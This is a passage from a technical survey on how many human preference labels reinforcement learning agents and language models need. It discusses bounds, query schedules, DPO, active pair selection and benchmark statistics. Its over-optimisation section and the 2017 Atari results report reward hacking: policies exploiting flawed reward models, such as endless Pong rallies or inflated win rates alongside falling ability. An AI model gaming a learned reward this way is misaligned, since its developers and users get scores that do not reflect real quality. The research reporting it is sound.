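where κ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from choices. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten features, S²Ad is 100 million. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues asked about every pair, so its label count included this term too. Zhan and colleagues remove it from the labels because learning how the environment works doesn't require a teacher. The trajectories can also serve for several different rewards, though each reward needs its own labels.

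Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ is roughly

κ = 2 + exp(r) + exp(−r)

where r is the largest possible difference in return between two trajectories. It is about 5 when r is 1, 150 when r is 5, and 22,000 when r is 10. Since the bound contains κ², raising r from 1 to 10 multiplies the number of labels by about 19 million. The trouble is that answers about very unequal trajectories reveal almost nothing about the size of the difference. The teacher picks the better trajectory 99.995% of the time when the difference is 10 and 99.998% of the time when it is 11.

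Zhan and colleagues suggest instead asking the teacher to compare two actions in the same situation, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. One bad action usually lowers the total reward much less than a whole bad trajectory does, so the exponential applies to a smaller number. But the teacher then has to judge how well the agent could recover from each action, which may be hard for a quadruped's leg movements.

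Choosing pairs of policies is also a problem because it requires a search over all possible pairs. Wu and Sun describe searches of this kind as computationally intractable, as does *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the search by drawing a random reward function from those that are still plausible and training a policy on it. Their identification algorithm needs about κd³/ε² labels. With κ = 150 and ten features (d = 10), that is a fifteenth of κ²d²/ε², although the constants omitted from both formulas could change the comparison.

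A second algorithm from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues aims for low regret and asks its questions in batches. It uses experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the most informative measurements. For each pair of trajectories, let x be the list of differences between their features. The algorithm tracks the matrix

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. The larger the determinant of V, the smaller the range of reward weights that still fit the answers. The agent collects pairs without asking about them until the determinant would have grown by a set factor, such as two. The algorithm then picks queries from the batch one at a time, always taking the pair that increases the determinant most. It stops once the determinant is as large as it would be if the teacher had compared every pair once.

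Suppose a reward has two features, speed and posture, and V starts with an entry of 1 for each. In nine of the ten pairs in a batch, the trajectories differ by one unit of speed, and in the tenth they differ by one unit of posture. Asking about every pair once gives V entries of 10 and 2, and a determinant of 20. Asking four questions about speed and three about posture gives entries of 5 and 4, so seven queries reach the same determinant as ten. But this requires asking about the same posture pair three times. The theory assumes that each repetition gets an independent answer, while a person would probably remember their last answer and repeat it.

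Batches also make the teacher's job easier to organise. With ten features of limited size, a discount factor of 0.99 and a growth factor of two, the bound allows at most about 230 sessions in 10,000 rounds, and several people could share the work in each session. Batching doesn't reduce the worst-case number of queries, because the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues still applies.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on balancing a pole on a cart, using scripted labels and ten runs. All versions performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The version with experimental design did best and used far fewer queries than the others. The result is encouraging, but balancing a pole is much easier than making a quadruped walk.

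### What the bounds can't tell us about deep networks

All these guarantees require a known, limited set of features or a similar limit on the reward's complexity. A deep reward model learns its features from the labels. If d were the number of weights in PEBBLE's reward model, roughly 131,000, d³ would be about 2 × 10¹⁵, yet a walker can learn to walk from a few hundred labels. The number of weights is clearly the wrong value for d, but there is no agreed way to calculate the right one.

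The factor κ causes a similar problem. The walker's return can range from 0 to 1,000, so if a teacher compared whole episodes and followed the Bradley-Terry model on that scale, κ would have 435 digits. These formulas give the number of labels that would be enough in the worst case, and an ordinary task may need far fewer.

For early learning, the greater limitation of the bounds is what they assume happens within a round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume access to a reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward, and they call it in every round, so a single round can contain an entire training run. PEBBLE queries the teacher again after 20,000 environment steps, when the policy is usually still far from optimal for the current reward model. The bounds limit how many labels are needed to learn what the teacher wants, but they give little information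 about how soon an agent will be able to do it.

### Measured budgets

A budget curve shows how much extra labels help by plotting performance against the total number of queries allowed, with separate agents trained at each budget. It flattens when a larger budget would no longer help. A single agent's learning curve can flatten much earlier, for instance because the agent has run out of queries, so a flat learning curve doesn't show that more labels would be useless.

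Metcalf and colleagues compared several methods at two budgets per task. For a given task, teaching stopped at the same episode under both budgets, so the larger budget meant more queries per session, not a longer teaching period. The table shows how far PEBBLE's average score fell short of the reference agent's. The last column gives the fraction of the shortfall that would remain if the shortfall were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

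| Task | Labels | Shortfall with fewer labels | Shortfall with more labels | Fraction remaining | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 and 500 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 and 500 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 and 500 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Button press | 2,500 and 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 and 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

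The walker and button press follow the rule closely, but this is probably a coincidence. The scripted teacher made no mistakes, so the usual reason for the rule doesn't apply, and two label budgets are too few to show the shape of the curve. The differences between tasks are more informative. Ten times as many labels removed most of the shortfall on the walker and the cheetah, but less than a third of it on the quadruped.

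On the Sweep Into task, going from 2,500 to 10,000 labels raised PEBBLE's score by only 0.13. At three to five seconds per query, the extra 7,500 labels would take a person 6 to 10 hours. Performance can still improve beyond 10,000 labels, since Lee, Smith and Abbeel got PEBBLE to match its reference agent on this task with many more labels.

When more labels barely improve performance, the cause may also be the method rather than the task. On the cheetah, SURF did hardly any better with 500 labels than with 50, but the dynamics-aware agents improved with the larger budget. On the quadruped, RUNE rose from 0.44 to 1.10 with more labels, while PEBBLE improved only slightly. More labels can't help much if something else limits the agent. For example, when PEBBLE had to learn walking from camera images, it still did badly with 1,000 labels.

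More efficient methods tend to reach the flat part of the curve sooner. In the walker experiments by Hu and colleagues, QPA gained 3.3 points of return per extra label between 60 and 100 labels, but only 1.2 between 100 and 150, and at 150 labels it was close to the reference agent. PEBBLE gained 4.6 and then 3.6 points per label over the same ranges and was still far behind, so it had much more to gain from a larger budget. Both methods reduced their shortfall faster than the square-root rule predicts. Under that rule, 63% of the shortfall would remain after going from 60 to 150 labels, but QPA had 31% left and PEBBLE had 51%.

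In the 2017 robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues, most of the benefit came with the first 700 labels, and doubling the number of labels added little. They trained three reward networks, each on a resample of the labels that left out a fraction 1/e of them on average. With 700 labels, each network therefore trained on about 440 distinct ones and used the rest to check for overfitting.

The Atari results were more uneven. With 3,300 scripted labels, the agents matched or came close to their reference agents on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents with scripted labels eventually got close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they did not catch up with any number of labels tested, though more labels still helped. On Breakout, the agent reached a score of about 20, or 50 with enough labels.

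The number of labels at which performance levels off therefore depends on the task and the method. A few hundred can be enough for simple locomotion, but some methods still improve on the quadruped with more than 500, and 10,000 are too few for PEBBLE on the sweep into task. These figures come from scripted teachers. People make mistakes, so with human teachers it would probably take more labels for performance to level off.

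### When to ask

Two agents given the same number of labels can learn differently if they receive them at different times, because an earlier label can influence more of the training. In a run of a million steps, a label from step 20,000 can influence nearly all of the agent's practice, while one from step 800,000 can influence only the last fifth. An agent with a good reward model early on also produces better behaviour for the teacher to compare.

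The drawback is that early labels only cover early behaviour. Suppose a teacher gives 300 labels while a walking robot is still falling over. The reward model learns that an upright torso is better than a horizontal one, and this soon gets the robot on its feet. From then on, the torso is nearly always upright. The labels contain little information about whether a step forwards is better than a step on the spot, so the model's rewards for different ways of walking are guesses. If the teacher had saved 200 of those labels, the robot might have taken longer to stand up, but the teacher could have used them to compare its first steps.

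Christiano and colleagues tested collecting every label at the start of training. They used 700 scripted labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,000 labels and three runs for each Atari game. The Atari agents performed poorly, and this is unlikely to be because they had slightly fewer labels than the 5,500 used for the ordinary agents. They conclude that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximising this part led to strange behaviour, such as endless rallies in Pong.

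This seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues, who prove that a teacher can answer every question in one session before the agent learns the task. But their algorithm first explores until its trajectories differ in every way that matters to the reward, whereas the 2017 agents showed the teacher clips from an untrained policy. Their algorithm also assumes that the reward is linear in known features, so what it learns about a feature from one trajectory applies to all the others. What a deep network learns from one trajectory may not apply to others. For example, it might learn from falls that leaning forward is bad, and then penalise the slight lean that a fast walk requires.

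The usual 2017 schedule spread the labels out instead. On Atari, the first 500 of 5,500 came from the untrained policy, a smaller share than on the robots, and the query rate then fell in steps, roughly in proportion to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of training frames. After 50 million frames, the rate was about an eleventh of what it had been at first. Christiano and colleagues also trained the Atari reward model on the first labels before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that it would settle into a bad policy while the rewards were still meaningless.

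The Atari reward model also trained on only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that labels about new behaviour would have enough weight. If the schedule held exactly, the teacher would have given the 3,000th label after about 12 million frames, and the labels from the untrained policy would then have begun to drop out. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 no longer had any direct effect on the reward model, though they had shaped the policy that produced the later clips.

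In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared three less extreme schedules for PEBBLE, all with the same total number of queries. One spread the queries evenly over the sessions, one put more at the start, and one put more towards the end. The first session was twice as large in the front-loaded schedule as in the even one, and half as large in the back-loaded one (for example, 200 or 50 queries instead of 100). Across ten runs with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes, neither alternative brought a large gain in most environments, and Lee and colleagues judged both less effective than the even schedule.

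Timing may still matter. PEBBLE's exploration phase makes the first clips more varied than those from an untrained policy, so early questions are less likely to be wasted. In the locomotion tasks, the even schedule's ten labeling sessions also ended early, after about 200,000 steps on the walker and 300,000 on the quadruped. Even the back-loaded schedule may have finished fairly early in training. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if a teacher saved a substantial share of the labels for a policy that already worked well.

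QPA stopped improving on the quadruped after its queries ran out, which suggests that labels collected late in training can matter. Hu and colleagues chose when to end the queries to match earlier experiments with SURF, which made the methods easier to compare but wasn't necessarily best for QPA.

The even schedule can be demanding for a person. On the robot-arm tasks in *B-Pref*, a budget of 10,000 queries means 200 sessions of 50 queries, one session every 5,000 steps. A physical arm that acts twenty times a second would take about four minutes for 5,000 steps, and the teacher would need another two and a half to four minutes to answer the 50 queries, so the teacher would have to stay beside the robot for the whole run. People also don't keep to schedules exactly. In the 2017 experiments, the hopper made irregular progress with human labels, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to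 one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a schedule that adapts during training might do better than any fixed rule. Wu and Sun's algorithm already does this by querying the teacher whenever its reward models disagree enough. It would tend to query often at the start, less often as the reward models came to agree, and more often again if the agent discovered a new way of moving. If the reward models were deep networks, however, they might all make the same mistake, and the algorithm would then stop querying when another label was needed.

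## Language models trained on few comparisons

A language model can already write fluently when preference training begins, because it has learned from a vast amount of text and usually from example answers too. Preference training only has to make it give some of its possible answers more often than others. A robot's first clips, by contrast, show it twitching or falling over, so its teacher has little to compare.

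The training loop is otherwise much the same, and most papers on language models call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy is the language model, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. In each query, the teacher compares two answers to the same prompt. The reward model usually gives each answer a single score, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the two scores to predict which answer the teacher will choose.

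Environment steps matter much less for language models, because a program can generate a hundred answers to a prompt without risking damage to a robot, while an expert's time to judge two of them is expensive. Researchers therefore plot performance against the number of labels. They usually report a win rate, the average probability that a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement. The judge is usually another model, so the win rate is only as reliable as that model's judgments.

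### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

In offline preference training, all the comparisons are collected before training starts. The starting model typically writes all the answers, and the teacher labels them. In online training, the teacher compares answers from the current model, so the labels cover its latest behaviour. A language model trained offline may still write new answers for a reward model to score, unlike a robot that learns only from recordings. In this respect it is closer to the 2017 agents that received every label at the start.

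*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, reports that online training clearly outperformed offline training. Neither the quality nor the range of the fixed answers used in offline training could alone explain the gap. Models trained offline were better at recognising which of two answers people prefer, but models trained online wrote better answers. In Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments, too, better predictions of the teacher's choices did not guarantee better behaviour.

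### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on the teacher's choices without a separate reward model. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, explain that the language model itself defines a reward. An answer's reward depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than a fixed reference model, usually the model before preference training:

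reward(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the two models' probabilities of writing answer y. If the teacher prefers A to B, the last term cancels and the reward gap is

Δ = β [ log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ]

The loss is the usual log(1 + exp(−Δ)). Before training, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 0.5. Raising that probability to 0.73 requires a Δ of 1, so if β is 0.1, the difference in brackets has to reach 10. The model could achieve this by making A about 150 times more likely and B about 150 times less likely, which in answers of 100 tokens changes each token's probability by only about 5%. A larger β requires a smaller change for the same prediction, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

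DPO saves memory and computation by training without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm. This doesn't by itself reduce the number of labels needed. A separate reward model could reduce that number, because it can score answers that no teacher has compared.

### Choosing two answers out of a hundred

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, asked how much a better choice of answer pairs could save. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, works as follows:

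1. Gemini Nano, a small language model, writes 100 answers to a prompt.
2. Ten small reward networks score every answer. They start from different random weights, and a penalty for moving far from those weights preserves some of their differences.
3. The program picks one network at random and takes its favourite answer.
4. It picks networks at random until one has a different favourite, which becomes the second answer. After 30 failed tries, it takes any answer at random.
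5. The teacher compares the two answers. After 32 queries, the networks train on recent labels.

The alternatives included random pairs and infomax, which is essentially disagreement selection. This invented example with three networks shows how infomax differs from double Thompson sampling.

| Answer | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
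| C | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Infomax picks C and D because the predicted probability that the teacher prefers C ranges from 0.12 to 0.88 across the networks. But every network already rates both below A and B, so the result would hardly affect what the model writes. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, the only two answers that any network rates highest.

In the experiments, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that infomax used queries to gather information that didn't help find the best answer. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels.

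A reward model, rather than a person, labeled these queries and judged the win rates. It was built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data. Its labels were far noisier than those from the scripts usually used in robot experiments. When it labeled the same query twice, the two labels matched only about 62% of the time, which corresponds to picking its preferred answer about three times in four. At that error rate, a label carries at most about 0.2 bits of information.

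The language model did not change during this experiment. For each test prompt, it generated 100 answers and the learned reward model picked one. The results therefore show that better queries produced a reward model that was better at choosing among answers, but not that better queries would speed up training of the language model.

### Training the model as the labels arrive

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trains Gemma, a model with nine billion parameters, in batches of 64 prompts. Gemma writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks help choose one pair of them to compare. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback labels the pairs. Gemma and its own reward model are both updated before the next batch.

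To update Gemma, the program makes each answer more or less likely according to the signal

signal for A = P(A over B) − ½ + ε

where P is the learned reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number. If P is 0.7, the signals without ε are 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. With an ε of 0.02, they would be 0.22 and −0.18. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding ε prevented the collapse without the slower learning rate that could otherwise delay it.

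The full method performed as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline training did with 200,000. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so choosing the pairs accounted for only part of this tenfold reduction in labels. A version that retrained everything after every 25,600 labels also outperformed offline training.

Surprisingly, Asghari and colleagues had success choosing pairs by the infomax rule, which had fallen behind in 2024. It may have worked this time partly because the candidates came from a model that kept improving, so fewer of them were bad answers. This would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that robots learn faster from labels on their recent behaviour.

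The separate reward model also seems to have helped. For every 64 labels, Gemma learned from up to 256 pairs of answers, most of them scored only by the reward model. Asghari and colleagues' best version without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online method. This is evidence against relying on DPO when labels are scarce, although it comes from one group's attempts to tune both approaches.

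Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion offline ones. Unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured, this thousandfold saving is a guess about what happens far outside the data. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate and extended it, in the offline case to 5,000 times as many labels as they had used. This assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 1, whereas every curve in the 2024 experiments appeared to level off.

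### When random pairs are hard to beat

*ActiveDPO* chooses which pairs to label without a separate reward model. In each round, the language model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and the program selects 50 for labelling. For every pair, it calculates how the model's weights would have to change to raise one answer's reward relative to the other's. It prefers pairs whose weight changes differ from those of pairs already selected. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' experimental design follows the same principle but uses known features instead of a network's weights.

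Lin and colleagues tested three models with two to seven billion parameters on summarising posts and writing long answers to questions. With equal numbers of labels, their rule for choosing what to label generally led to higher rewards than random selection and two other rules. They didn't report how many labels each method needed to reach a given win rate. The reward model that labelled the answers also scored the final answers, on only 100 prompts per task.

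The most useful comparisons can depend on the model. In one experiment, two copies of Gemma were trained on different example answers, and the set of comparisons that helped one copy most helped the other least. Comparisons chosen because they are informative for one model may therefore not reduce the number of labels another model needs.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection of pairs gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The study trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When this model was trained for harmlessness with two of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of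 10 to 12 points, mostly because some runs collapsed, while active selection barely lowered it.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which picks prompts with varied answers and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Lin and colleagues tested a rule from the same earlier work and also found it unreliable, sometimes worse than random selection. They suggest that it helps early, when many of the large predicted differences are wrong, but that later the model is usually right about such pairs and learns little from their labels. The negative result therefore applies to a rule that selects clear-cut pairs, not to infomax, which selects disputed ones.

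### Adding comparisons to a biased set

Developers often have old comparisons and can collect only a limited number of new ones. The old labels may cover the wrong behaviour or come from an unreliable rater. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a method can use both old and new comparisons while accounting for the rater's competence.

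The rater model has two parameters. β measures how consistently the rater follows their own judgement, and λ measures how close that judgement is to the true reward. If the rater judges one trajectory's reward to be 1 higher than another's, they pick it 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 5. A program that assumes β = 5 when the true value is 1 will treat the rater's answers as much more reliable than they are.

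The method uses the old comparisons to set an initial probability distribution over the reward and over how the environment responds to actions. In each online round, it draws two possible pairs of reward and environment from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, and asks the rater to compare one trajectory from each policy. This resembles double Thompson sampling, but with policies in place of answers. New comparisons can cover behaviour missing from the old ones, but they can't correct a rater's misunderstanding if the same rater answers them.

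In two small simulated tasks, larger old datasets and more competent raters led to better final policies. The method also beat two baselines, though one of them received no old data. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the method on image generation, starting with 50,000 human preferences and using automatic quality scores as the online labels. They discuss language models as a motivation but didn't train one, so it is unclear how well the method would repair a biased set of text comparisons.

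### Comparing sentences instead of whole answers

A single label for a long answer has the same weakness as a label for a long clip, because it doesn't show which part the teacher liked. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train a policy directly from comparisons of segments, with neither a reward model nor a critic. They ask about each pair several times and convert the share of answers that favour A into an estimated difference in value:

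D = log( share for A / share for B )

If 40 of 50 answers favour A, D is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. The update then makes the actions in A more likely, by an amount that depends on D. Their model of the teacher also includes how well the policy is likely to do after the segment ends, so it allows for some of the foresight that Knox and colleagues observed in people.

In the language test, SP3O trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to continue text without toxic language. SP3O compared individual sentences, and an automatic toxicity classifier supplied the labels. It outperformed online DPO and did about as well as P3O, an earlier method that compares whole answers. When the answers grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two methods slowed down. The total amount of text to judge stayed the same, but SP3O split it into more pairs and so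 received more labels.

SP3O needs many labels. In the robot experiments, the simulated teacher answered every query 50 times. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, that means 45,000 answers per policy update and 4.5 million in a run of 100 updates. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched its reference agents on three robots. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs extensive feedback throughout training, because it has no reward model to replace the teacher's answers once they stop.

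### Over-optimisation

A reward model trained on few labels scores some answers too highly. Training the language model to get high scores makes it produce more of these answers, so the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality levels off and then falls. This is called over-optimisation. Similarly, the robot learns to bend its knee because its reward model wrongly scores that movement as good walking.

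Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then trained language models to satisfy the smaller ones. The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from where they started.

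An early lead can reverse under this formula. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5, and two runs use the same reward model, but d grows twice as fast in one as in the other. When the faster run reaches d = 2.7, it leads by 1.36 to 1.15. When both runs have trained for twice as long, the faster run has fallen to 0.85 and the slower one has risen to 1.36.

More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. This threshold may depend on the task and the models, but it is well above the few hundred labels that can be enough for a simulated walker.

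DPO has the same problem even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO-type methods, as judged by GPT-4. Discouraging long answers didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

A model's win rate can rise while its general ability falls if the judge misses the same flaws as the training signal. With a weak reward model as judge, some of Oh and colleagues' models reached win rates above 0.9 while their accuracy on general benchmarks dropped by more than 10 points. On a plot of win rate against number of labels, these models would appear to learn fastest.

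The safe distance depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for comparisons chosen in advance:

gain in true reward ≤ s √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, s is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The experiments used up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the predicted shape fitted the results closely.

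This slow growth also helps explain the large savings reported for online training. If p is 1%, the limit is 3.5s with 20,000 labels and 4.1s with 200,000. Ten times as many labels raise it by only 18%, so if offline training follows this curve, a method that earns 18% more reward can appear ten times as efficient. The saving in labels is real, but the answers may improve only modestly.

### Lessons from robots that remain untested

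Labelling an agent's current behaviour helps with both robots and language models. PEBBLE's exploration phase has no obvious equivalent for language models, because they can already produce varied answers. Generating 16 or 100 candidate answers and showing the teacher two of them serves a similar purpose, but this works only if some of the candidates are good. The teacher cannot reward a correct proof, for example, if the model never writes one.

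None of these language experiments tests the methods that worked best for robots with a few hundred labels, such as learning the environment's dynamics before the first query or softening the labels. They also do not show how well active selection works with human raters, who may tire or disagree in ways that a reward model does not.

The experiments also mostly treat one answer as the whole task. Asghari and colleagues leave long conversations and AI agents, whose actions have delayed consequences, to future work. Such an agent has more in common with a robot, because an early mistake may show up only many steps later, practice can be slow or do damage, and the teacher may have to judge a short stretch of work without seeing how it turns out.

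## Comparing methods fairly across tasks

Comparing two methods on six tasks, with five runs of each method per task, produces sixty learning curves. A paper's abstract usually reduces them to one claim, for instance that the new method learns faster from the same number of queries. To make that claim, the researchers have to rescale the returns, average them, and decide which budgets and stages of training to compare. Each of these decisions can change which method appears better.

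### Putting returns on one scale

An average of a walker's return and a robot arm's success rate means nothing until both are on the same scale. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues divide by the reference agent's result:

normalised return = average return of the preference-trained agent / average return of the reference agent

Agarwal and colleagues describe a version with two fixed points, which also takes account of what an agent earns by acting at random:

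normalised score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

Suppose a method earns 300, the reference agent 900 and a random agent 250. The method has barely improved on random actions, but its ratio to the reference, 300/900 = 0.33, could suggest that it is a third of the way to competence. Subtracting the random agent's result from both numbers gives (300 − 250)/(900 − 250) = 0.08. The two scores are close when random actions earn almost nothing.

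Both formulas put the same method first on any single task, but they can put different methods first when scores are averaged across tasks. In this invented example, the reference agent earns 900 on both tasks, and a random agent earns 250 on task 1 and 0 on task 2.

| Method | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Mean ratio | Mean with random subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 600 | 480 | 0.600 | 0.536 |
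| Y | 500 | 600 | 0.611 | 0.526 |

Subtracting the random return shrinks the range on task 1 from 900 points to 650, so X's lead there becomes a larger fraction of the range. Subtracting is usually the better choice for early learning, because early returns are close to the random return.

A score above 1 means that the agent beat the reference agent at that point in training. The agent may still be far from the best possible policy, since the reference agent may be poor. Suppose that after 100,000 steps the reference agent has a return of only 50 on one task and the method has 150, a ratio of 3.0. If the method scores 0.5 on each of four other tasks, its average is 1.0, which suggests that it matches the reference agent even though it is far behind on four of the five tasks. Dividing by the reference agent's final return of 900 would lower the first task's score to 0.17.

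Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem in Procgen, a set of sixteen video games. Researchers often divide Procgen scores by those of a standard algorithm, and a few games with very high ratios then dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend instead rescaling each game's scores by the estimated lowest and highest possible scores.

Ratios from different papers also depend on how well each paper's reference agent learned. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the running cheetah's reference agent earned 812, so PEBBLE's 521 gives a ratio of 0.64. If the reference agent had earned only 700, the same PEBBLE agent would have a ratio of 0.74.

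### One failed run in ten

Suppose ten runs of a method on one task have these normalised scores:

0.05, 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.88

Nine of the ten runs learned the task, with a mean score of 0.83. The tenth made no progress, which lowered the method's mean by 0.08, to 0.75.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A quarter of ten scores is 2.5, but here dropping either two or three from each end gives 0.825. The failure barely changes the result, which would be 0.83 without it.

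The median is robust to failures too, but it depends on only the middle one or two scores. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a median across tasks stays the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half of them. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For one Atari agent, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, more than a third of the agent's 0.08 lead over another agent.

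The interquartile mean also has drawbacks. Suppose a rival method scores 0.80 in all ten runs. Its mean is higher, at 0.80 versus 0.75, but its interquartile mean is lower, at 0.80 versus 0.825. Someone who can train only one physical robot might reasonably prefer the rival, since none of its runs failed. The interquartile mean can also exclude a whole task. With ten runs on each of six tasks, it leaves out the fifteen lowest scores. If these include all ten runs on the hardest task, doubling every score on that task may not change the result.

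A performance profile plots, for every score τ, the share of runs that scored above τ, so it shows variation that a single number would hide. In the example, 90% of the first method's runs score above 0.5, compared with 100% of the rival's. Above 0.8, it is 70% of the first method's runs and none of the rival's. The two profiles cross, so the better choice depends on the score the user needs. If one profile is higher everywhere, that method is better for any target score, but Agarwal and colleagues note that this rarely happens in benchmarks with many tasks. A profile of scores at an early checkpoint shows whether an early lead comes from most runs or from a few lucky ones.

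### What five runs can establish

Researchers use few runs because training takes a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues report that three to ten runs per task are typical, and that five runs on each of more than fifty Atari games would take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

An interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. To calculate a stratified bootstrap interval, a program randomly draws runs from each task, as many as the study has for that task. It draws with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of all the drawn runs, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Drawing within each task keeps every task's share of the data constant. Agarwal and colleagues checked such intervals against 200 runs of an Atari agent and found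 that ten runs per game were enough for reliable intervals, but three runs produced intervals that were too narrow.

These intervals reflect only the variation between runs on the same six tasks, so they don't indicate how the methods would compare on other tasks.

Five runs per method can establish a large early lead. If two methods are equally good, the chance that all five runs of one beat all five runs of the other is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. A modest lead is harder to establish. If the scores of both methods vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the difference between their means extends 0.29 on either side with five runs each, 0.19 with ten and 0.08 with fifty. With five runs, a measured lead of 0.15 is therefore compatible with a true lead of zero or of 0.4.

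Five runs also give little information about rare failures. If all five succeed, a bootstrap interval for that task has zero width, because every resample contains only successes. But a method that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Testing each agent more often doesn't make up for having few runs. Hu and colleagues test their agents every 10,000 steps, which gives a hundred checkpoints in a million-step run. But a run that gets lucky early may stay ahead at many of those checkpoints, so the study still has only five independent results per method. More checkpoints also give researchers more chances to find one where their method leads, so an early lead is weak evidence if they chose the checkpoint after seeing the curves.

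Agarwal and colleagues measured how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement by comparing two sets of scores from the same Atari agent, one of them raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians across 26 games, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They needed fewer runs with the interquartile mean. They also reanalysed published results on six Control Suite tasks and found that most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on. They concluded that many of the reported gains were due to chance.

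### Equal terms

More runs make a comparison more precise, but they don't correct for conditions that differ between methods. The table lists conditions that can produce an early lead if they differ.

| Condition | How a difference can produce an early lead |
|---|---|
| Query budget and clip length | More queries or longer clips show the teacher more behaviour |
| Query timing | Labels that arrive sooner can guide more of the early practice |
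| Pre-training steps | The agent has a head start, especially if the curve leaves these steps out |
| Prior data | Labels or recordings from earlier tasks replace some of the teacher's answers |
| Network size | A different network may learn faster with any method |
| Updates per environment step | More updates get more out of the same experience |
| Tuning effort | More trials give more chances to find settings that suit the task |

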